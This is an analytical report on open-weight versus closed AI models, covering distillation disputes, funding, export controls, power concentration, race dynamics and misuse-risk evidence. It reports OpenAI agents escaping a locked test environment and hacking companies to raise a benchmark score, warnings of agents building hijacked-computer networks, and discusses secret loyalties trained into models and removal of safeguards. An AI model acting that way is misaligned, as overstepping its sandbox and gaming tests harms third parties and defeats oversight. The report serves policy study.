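In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by querying it on a large scale. Epoch calculates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as much as it takes to distil R1 into a smaller model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch cites, thinks this amount of data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

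The American government took up the complaint in the summer. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Moonshot denied it. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Axios treated the allegations as unproven, describing what would follow "if" officials could substantiate them.

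According to The Decoder, K3's weak cyber results support the accusation. Its reasoning is presumably that Claude refuses many requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Moonshot might have spent less effort on cyber training or lacked the chips for it, and other open models are also behind in this field.

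Anthropic can see from its own records whether a group of accounts sent Claude millions of similar questions, but only the developer knows for certain whether it trained on the answers. Even if it did, someone would have to estimate how much worse the model would have been without them, and Epoch's "several times less" is the author's interpretation of evidence he calls patchy. It is therefore plausible that Chinese developers distilled American models, but there is little public evidence that K3 is mainly a copy.

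Even Amodei claims only that distillation can bring Chinese models close to the American frontier, not level with it. If he is right, a developer that relies on distillation needs another developer to stay ahead of it.

### What copying does to the leaders' income

This creates a problem for anyone who wants both kinds of model to thrive. Suppose a closed model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs while it leads, but only $100 million a month once an open model matches it. With a six-month lead, the developer recovers its money before the open model arrives. With a four-month lead, it has recovered only $2 billion by then and needs ten more months to earn the rest, and customers may have moved to a newer model long before that. Investors would be less willing to pay for the next model, and open developers would eventually have less to copy.

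The worry is reasonable because the leading AI companies aren't yet profitable. Epoch says research costs are the main reason, and a company that copies can avoid part of those costs. The SemiAnalysis article describes a widespread fear that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity with thin profit margins.

So far the leaders' sales don't support this. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich, yet they put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. Customers evidently still pay for a better model when mistakes are expensive. But revenue isn't profit, and the two open models had been out only a short time.

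Closed developers also gain from open ones. They read academic papers and hire researchers who learned their skills on open models, and when DeepSeek publishes a method that saves computing power, a richer rival can apply it with ten times as many chips. Nobody has reliably measured these benefits, so it is impossible to say which side gains more. But both sides learn from each other's methods, whereas a leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers, so closed laboratories have a better case against distillation than against copying in general.

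Closed developers can also protect themselves without a new law, by keeping their best models for internal use or for selected customers. Epoch lists this among the limits on distillation. Withholding them would slow developers trying to catch up, but it would also deny the best models to ordinary customers, who are supposed to benefit from competition.

### Who pays for models given away

Publishing weights lets other hosts undercut the developer, but developers that do it tend to have more than one reason.

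The most secure way to fund open models is to sell something else. Nvidia can afford to give open-weight models away if they spread AI use and so "[drive] up sales of chips", as Shepard (2026) put it in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Amazon earns money by renting out the servers that run Ergo. Neither company needs to profit from the model itself, and neither has much reason to publish a model that would damage its main business.

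Developers without a chip or cloud business rely heavily on investors. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion and Moonshot about $2 billion, according to an opinion piece from Blaze Media (2026). In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. Investors who pay about 600 times a company's yearly revenue expect it to earn far more later, and releasing weights for free may then seem too expensive.

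Publishing weights also earned Chinese companies trust. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that the practice won them users and recognition worldwide at the cost of revenue. That reputation helps sell paid services, and Z.ai now offers its models through Amazon's cloud.

Some developers delay releasing weights or keep some models closed, which helps them earn money from paid access. Moonshot launched K3 as a paid service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so it would have no competition from other hosts for eleven days. A longer delay would earn more, but it would also make the weights less useful on release, because models become outdated quickly. Alibaba has published the weights of many smaller Qwen models while selling access to larger ones such as Qwen3-Max. A restrictive licence can also bring in revenue by requiring large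 commercial users to pay.

Governments pay for some open models directly, as Switzerland did with Apertus. China's contribution is harder to measure. According to Blaze Media, a US congressional advisory commission on China argues that the country has committed fully to open models, but this describes a strategy, not how much public money any particular model received.

### Whether the supply will last

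On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would restrict the export of weights and source code for models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10^26 training operations, about 17 times Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

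The ranking rule matters most for the argument about frontier models, because a Chinese developer would face controls if its models ranked highly enough. Developers could still export smaller and weaker models freely, so the cheap models that do routine work seem fairly safe from restriction.

The draft doesn't cover open-source technology that is already public, and it promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exporting open-source AI. The public could comment until 15 November, but developers must register exports of the listed technologies in the meantime. ChinaTalk found no precedent for that requirement in earlier revisions of the list. Shivam reports that the restrictions would not apply to access through apps and paid interfaces. This gives a developer with a very strong model another reason to sell access rather than release the weights.

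*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the release of open models but isn't doing so now. Her reading fits the draft better, because the draft offers automatic licences. Even on her reading, users who chose Chinese weights to avoid depending on a foreign government would now depend on one for every new version.

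American policy also affects the supply. Chinese developers make up for export controls partly by renting chips abroad, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this "remote access", as CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* (2026) notes. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. If so, open models would fall further behind even if Chinese developers published everything they make.

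Companies also change their minds, Meta most visibly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Within two years Meta had released Muse Spark as a closed model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgement that a Meta model, which had reached a "high risk" threshold before safety measures, "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta published weights again in August 2026, with Muse Glimmer. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Epoch saw signs in early 2026 that Alibaba was turning towards them.

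If Chinese developers published less, American companies would have to supply more of the largest open models. Nvidia has a lasting motive to do so, and Amazon may have one too. A start-up such as Reflection needs money from customers or investors, so it faces the same pressure to charge as Z.ai.

Countries that want to depend on neither the United States nor China have even less choice. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls Mistral the closest thing to a leading open-weight laboratory outside the two countries. Its index of national AI projects includes six built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, among them Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. The most recent of the six dates from February 2025.

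## Whether more developers disperse power or add danger

The fourth premise is that a larger number of capable developers disperses economic and political power. This is plausible for developers that train their own models, but less so for the thousands of organisations that adapt someone else's. More developers can also speed up a dangerous race and make a reckless release more likely. How much they add to these dangers depends on what they know about each other and whether they make the same mistakes.

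### What a single dominant developer could do

If one company had by far the best AI, it could refuse to serve a country, raise its prices at will, or quietly train its model to favour its own interests. Customers could leave if they had good alternatives. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names two major risks from AI, which are that humans lose control of it and that power becomes too concentrated in one person or company.

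Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power in a country have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company might train a secret loyalty into models that the government later deploys. A small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

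Having several developers helps most against exclusive access, because other people then have comparable AI for defense. It also limits what a secret loyalty can achieve, since one corrupted model would control fewer institutions and rival models could be used to check its work. Outsiders can test an open-weight model for secret loyalties, although they could miss one as easily as any other backdoor.

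Open weights could make the first danger worse. If a president wants an army of obedient AI agents, the vendor of a closed model can refuse to supply them. A government that holds the weights doesn't need the vendor's consent, and it can fine-tune the model to stop it from refusing orders. Open weights therefore reduce developers' power but also remove a possible check on their most powerful customers.

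Organisations with the same weights can still differ in power, because a company that can run a million copies of a model at once can do far more than a university that can run a hundred. If open models are also months behind closed ones, two or three closed developers at the frontier may check each other better than a hundred organisations with older models could check them.

### When everyone depends on the same model

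The other argument for having many developers is that a flaw in one model doesn't affect everyone. Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "monoculture", after the farming practice that lets one disease destroy a whole crop. Suppose ten employers each use a different AI system to screen applicants, and each system has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. The chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If they all use the same system, the chance is 10%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where every decision-maker rejects the same person.

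Monoculture can also lower the average quality of decisions, even when nothing unusual goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff but gives both firms the same ranking.

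If two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own staff might have had a different favourite, and on average the first choice from a separate ranking is better than the second choice from an equally accurate shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that using the algorithm can be the better option for each firm whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. Their result requires that a separate first choice is better in this way, and that a firm does better when the firm choosing before it has a less accurate ranking.

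In an invented example, three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0. The staff rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for the staff and by 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
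| Firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is better for the firm in both columns, so both firms use it and get 6.18 instead of 6.21. This loss is only about half a percent, and a slightly better algorithm would eliminate it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. The larger worry is that every employer could reject the same applicant.

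Open-weight models don't automatically prevent shared faults, because many products can be built on one model, as the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen are. If a country's banks and hospitals use fifty AI products and forty are versions of Qwen, a fault in the original could affect most of the fifty. Fine-tuning removes some faults, but a company is unlikely to remove one it doesn't know about. Distillation can also pass one model's mistakes to others with different names and owners. The number of independently trained models is therefore a better measure of diversity than the number of products.

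### When extra competitors make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the classic argument that more developers add danger. In its mathematical model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

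A team's payoff is 1 if it builds the AI successfully and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and a disaster is now more likely in those cases by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

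s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with μ, because capability matters much more than cutting corners when μ is large.

Armstrong and his co-authors derive two similar formulas, one for teams that know only their own capability and one for teams that know every team's. The table applies all three formulas, with enmity set to 0.5.

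| What each team knows | Disaster risk, μ = 1: two teams | Five teams | Disaster risk, μ = 6: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When cutting corners helps a lot (μ = 1), five teams are riskier than two in every row. When capability matters much more (μ = 6), five teams are safer if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the more capable of two. With enmity at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ is above about 3.8.

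Today's developers publish test scores and study each other's products, so the bottom row is probably the closest to reality. In that row, extra teams always add risk because the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. The top two teams are likely to be closer together when there are more teams.

An open-weight developer in eighth place, seven months behind, does little to narrow that lead. The model's results for larger numbers of teams therefore give less reason to worry about open followers than they might seem to. Two closed laboratories with almost equal AI systems would already have a strong incentive to cut corners. Open developers would add to the pressure if they came close to first place, or if the runner-up used their published methods to catch up.

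Openness might also reduce enmity, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology and merging projects. A laboratory that expects to receive the winner's weights loses less by coming second. If the winner could instead use its AI to take lasting control of a country, every other team would have much more reason to take risks. Fear of concentrated power can therefore drive the race that many people hope to slow by having fewer developers.

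### The unilateralist's curse

In the race model, one developer wins, and only that developer can cause a disaster. In practice, a developer in tenth place could also publish a dangerous AI model, even if the developer cared only about the common good.

In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one to decide it was a good idea, and the animals later destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate the general problem that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

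Suppose a model is in fact too dangerous to publish, and each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them publishes it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Developers, each with a 5% chance of error | Anyone can publish alone | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 40% | Under 0.001% |

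This result depends most on the developers being independent of one another. If they all rely on the same research and have the same blind spots, they will tend to be wrong together, and ten of them will be only slightly more dangerous than one. The majority vote would then protect them much less than it does in the table.

The example also assumes that every developer is equally careful. If nine had a 1% chance of error and the tenth had a 30% chance, the chance of at least one error would be 36%, almost all of it from the tenth. Making the least careful developer more careful would then reduce the risk much more than having fewer careful ones.

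All ten developers must also have a model with the dangerous capability. At first only one or two might have it, but the number grows as others catch up. If two laboratories make the right decision this year, ten may have to make it next year, unless the first two discover the danger and convince the rest.

If every developer used the same test, which wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, and published every model that passed, the total risk would be 5% regardless of the number of developers. If each developer also used its own judgement, with the same independent errors as before, the risk for ten developers would be 5% of 40%, or 2%. But relying on a single test creates another monoculture, since any danger it misses could get past every developer. Two independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, would both miss a dangerous model only 0.25% of the time.

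Developers can reduce the problem without any agreement if each allows for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. In one example from Bostrom and his co-authors, the value of an action and the errors in judging it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act whenever their estimate of the value is above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 when two people can act, and to 1 when four can. A developer about to publish something that its competitors have withheld should ask what those competitors might know that it doesn't.

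The main objection is that many advances came from people who ignored the majority. For example, those with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's leak, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this difficulty. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that societies used to suppress independent thought so much that some extra boldness was useful.

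Having many developers also helps when a release would do good. Suppose each developer has an independent 20% chance of wrongly withholding a beneficial model. A single gatekeeper would withhold it 20% of the time, but ten developers would all withhold it only about once in ten million cases. More developers therefore make both good and bad releases more likely. That tradeoff is good for models whose mistakes society can correct, but it may be terrible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

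### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI development so society had time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

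A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. They worried that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Willison found that by 2 August 1,324 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever.

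The letter's signatories wanted to be able to slow down later. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of AI capabilities now. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Another was the July break-in, which he thought a more capable system could repeat on a much larger scale. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI agents acting against their developers' intentions might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

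He did not call for a halt to training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
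3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

The race model helps explain why the evaluators come first. A company that can't see its rivals' precautions has to assume they are cutting corners, but one that trusts the evaluators can risk being careful. The model gives less clear support for keeping the evaluators' findings about capabilities confidential. With enmity at 0.5, keeping rivals' capabilities secret lowers the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 6), but raises it when cutting corners helps a lot (μ = 1).

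Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to "a handful of entities" controlling it. The coup argument partly supports his objection. If a few closed laboratories slowed their releases but kept training, they would have exclusive access to increasingly powerful AI. Slowing training would avoid this, but outsiders would need a way to verify the slowdown.

However, a slowdown is easier to maintain with few participants. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can spoil a joint effort. If each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of breaking an agreement, a pact between two has about a 90% chance of surviving, and a pact among ten about 60%.

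The two aims are compatible if the rules are set by a larger group than the companies that have to slow down. Only a few companies can train frontier models, but legislatures, universities and independent evaluators can help decide what those companies must do. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, which would give elected representatives a larger role than a private agreement between companies would.

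### Whether open developers would undermine a slowdown

If closed laboratories halve their speed while open developers six months behind them continue at full speed, the open developers catch up by half a month every month and draw level after a year. By then, the closed laboratories are six months behind where they would otherwise have been. If the closed laboratories instead slow to a quarter of their usual speed, the open developers draw level after eight months, and the closed laboratories have again lost six months of progress. In this simple model, the longest delay the closed laboratories can create before someone overtakes them equals their original lead.

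Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Most estimates put open models three to ten months behind closed ones, so the closed laboratories probably couldn't gain that much time by themselves. If they stopped just short of a dangerous capability, the first developer to reach it might be one that publishes its weights.

One answer is that followers would slow down too, because they learn from the leaders. If the followers' speed fell by a quarter and the leaders' by half, the followers would need two years to catch up, and the delay would double to a year. Followers that rely heavily on distillation might slow even more. But they can still improve their own methods, and nobody knows how much of their progress depends on copying.

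Amodei wants to protect the lead with the limits on chip sales and distillation he proposed in July, and with stronger protection against model theft. According to Kumari, he accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. These measures could extend the lead, but they could also make his third step harder. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported that the state-run China Daily saw the proposal as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" and compared the companies' plan to a club whose rules were written before anyone had seen the guest list.

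Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, and that China is so far behind that a slowdown need not cost the West its lead. He may be right about revenue and the hardest scientific problems, but a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help someone carry out a cyberattack. A developer behind the frontier could therefore still defeat the purpose of a slowdown.

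The remaining option is an agreement that includes China. In September, neither government seemed eager. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. But China Daily argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control. An agreement on a few shared dangers therefore seems more achievable than a general slowdown.

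Such an agreement could cover open developers even if they never joined a pact between companies. China's draft export rules would let Beijing stop developers from releasing the country's most capable weights abroad. The rules could keep a dangerous model from becoming available for anyone to download, though they wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories from training one.

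## What publishing the weights makes irreversible

The fifth premise is that publishing the weights of highly capable models prevents at least as much harm as it causes, even though nobody can take them back. An export rule or a pact between laboratories can only help before the weights are released. How much this matters depends on what the model adds to what attackers can already do. Tests from 2025 were fairly reassuring on this point, but tests from 2026 are less so, at least for computer security.

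### What a developer gives up

In 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that publishes its weights can take these steps only against people who choose to use its own service.

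| What a developer can do about misuse | Closed model | After publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how people use the model | Yes | Only on its own service, or where a hosting company agrees to help |
| Block an account | Yes, though the person may open another | Only on its own service |
| Screen requests with a separate classifier | Yes | Only on its own service, because private users can leave the classifier out |
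| Repair a fault in the safeguards | Yes, for every customer at once | It can publish a better version, but the old copies keep working |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | It can ask websites to stop offering the file, but it can't reach existing copies |

Once the weights are public, AISI writes, "these options are lost permanently". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial exception. Companies that host open models know which ones their customers run, so a developer can arrange some monitoring with them. This might cover a customer of Amazon's Bedrock, but not someone running the model on their own hardware. A licence can also forbid harmful uses, but a person planning a crime has little reason to obey it.

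Some safeguards, such as a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests, are built into the published weights, but people who have the weights can remove those safeguards.

Irreversibility also makes open weights attractive to honest users, because nobody can suspend their access the way Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 in June. If a developer could remotely disable a criminal's copy, it could also disable a hospital's.

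### Whom a developer can cut off

Krikorian, of Mozilla, thinks critics of open weights overrate closed developers' powers. A laboratory can revoke access only because its contract with its customers allows it, so revocation affects only those customers. He argues that the attackers Amodei worries about "were never customers". Most of the laboratories that publish the strongest weights are beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. He concludes that there is no single kill switch.

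He is right that restricting American laboratories would not delete any copies of a model that people already have. But some dangerous users are evidently customers, since Anthropic found some among its own. They may prefer closed models because these are more capable and need no special hardware.

Krikorian's argument also has little bearing on the next release, because two million weaker models on Hugging Face don't make it harmless to add a much stronger one. His point is stronger if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model anyway, since withholding the first one would then only delay the danger. Even a delay has some value. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare for similar abilities to appear without safeguards.

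The other half of the reply is that closed models aren't secure either. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a closed model through its vendor's interface can weaken its safeguards. Closed weights can also leak. Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model in 2023, but copies soon spread beyond the people it had approved. Theft of a model's weights is as irreversible as their publication, and the developer may not know that anyone has them.

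A fair comparison therefore sets an open model against a closed model with imperfect safeguards. The closed model's developer still has an advantage because it can respond, as Anthropic did when it added a new classifier to Fable 5.

### Marginal risk, step by step

A model can give accurate answers about dangerous viruses without adding danger if the same facts are easy to find online. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older technology and public information. They adapted their six-step method from threat modelling in computer security. The table applies it to two common claims.

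| Step | Claim: an open model will help criminals find flaws in software | Claim: an open model will help a novice make a known virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have | A lone hacker, a small group or a government looks for flaws to exploit | Someone with no laboratory training tries to carry out a long procedure |
| 2. Describe the risk that exists without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and one flaw may be enough | Much of the information is public, but practical skill is scarce |
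| 3. Describe the existing defences | Several layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Obstacles that remain after someone has the information, such as getting materials |
| 4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk | Compare its results with those of existing tools and closed models | Compare novices who use it with novices who only search the internet |
| 5. Estimate how easily society can defend itself against the added risk | Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first | New vaccines and treatments take a long time to develop and distribute |
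| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep better access to good tools, and will use them | Results on written tests predict results in a laboratory |

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse this way and found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that automated searches for software flaws posed a low marginal risk. They knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models for this, and defenders could use the same tools. For biology, they cited two studies in which language models gave people little more access to the relevant information than the internet did.

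They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people without technical skill make these images of a specific person, often on an ordinary laptop, and there were already victims. Developers can put guardrails on closed image models, but users can easily get around guardrails on open ones. The method can therefore lead to a conclusion against open release when the evidence supports it.

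Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six-step framework has limits. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of publishing a model, which anyone deciding whether to publish must also consider. It also can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. This gap is more serious for an open model, because its developer can't respond when an unforeseen danger appears.

### OpenAI's test before gpt-oss

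An attacker can alter an open model once its weights are published. Most developers used to estimate such a model's danger by counting how often it refused harmful requests, which measures only the unaltered version. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an altered version could become.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed o3.

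In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the in-house tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity, where the altered model scored below o3 throughout and no model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

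OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach this level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

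How reassuring this is depends on what gpt-oss was compared with. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. If those safeguards worked well in practice, attackers could get less help from o3 than the researchers assumed, so gpt-oss added more than they estimated. But the researchers gave the rival open models no extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those.

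Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they may not have reached the model's full potential, because their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. They also worked for the company that wanted to publish the model, although SecureBio provided some outside scrutiny. Their results can't show much about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are far more capable. They warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the "High" level.

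Wallace and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in judging every release by its marginal risk. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success, and each new open model multiplies that chance by 1.1. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6%, and after 25 it is almost 11%. They therefore recommend considering the total risk as well.

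### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Scores on written tests may not predict what people can do with their hands. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

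The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Staff assessed their samples without knowing which group each came from.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
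| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the cell-culture result came close. The group with AI also did slightly better on most individual tasks and got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

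The models' mistakes seem to explain part of the disappointing result. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic sequences and materials, and novices had difficulty recognizing these errors. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

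Results are much more dramatic for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of such tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that leading models now outperform PhD-level scientists at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. AI seems to have removed much of the knowledge barrier while leaving practical skill as an obstacle. Hong and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describe the link between test scores and laboratory performance as understudied.

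The trial used closed models with their safety classifiers switched off, which made them similar in that respect to open-weight models without safeguards. They were also less capable than models that anyone can now download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that open model about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, since better models, more practised users and software built for biology could all increase the effect.

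The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It recruited only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

### Government tests of 2026 models

Government evaluators have tested newer open models, mainly in cybersecurity. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) when the request wasn't openly malicious. Any developer would find it difficult to make a model refuse these requests, because security professionals make them too.

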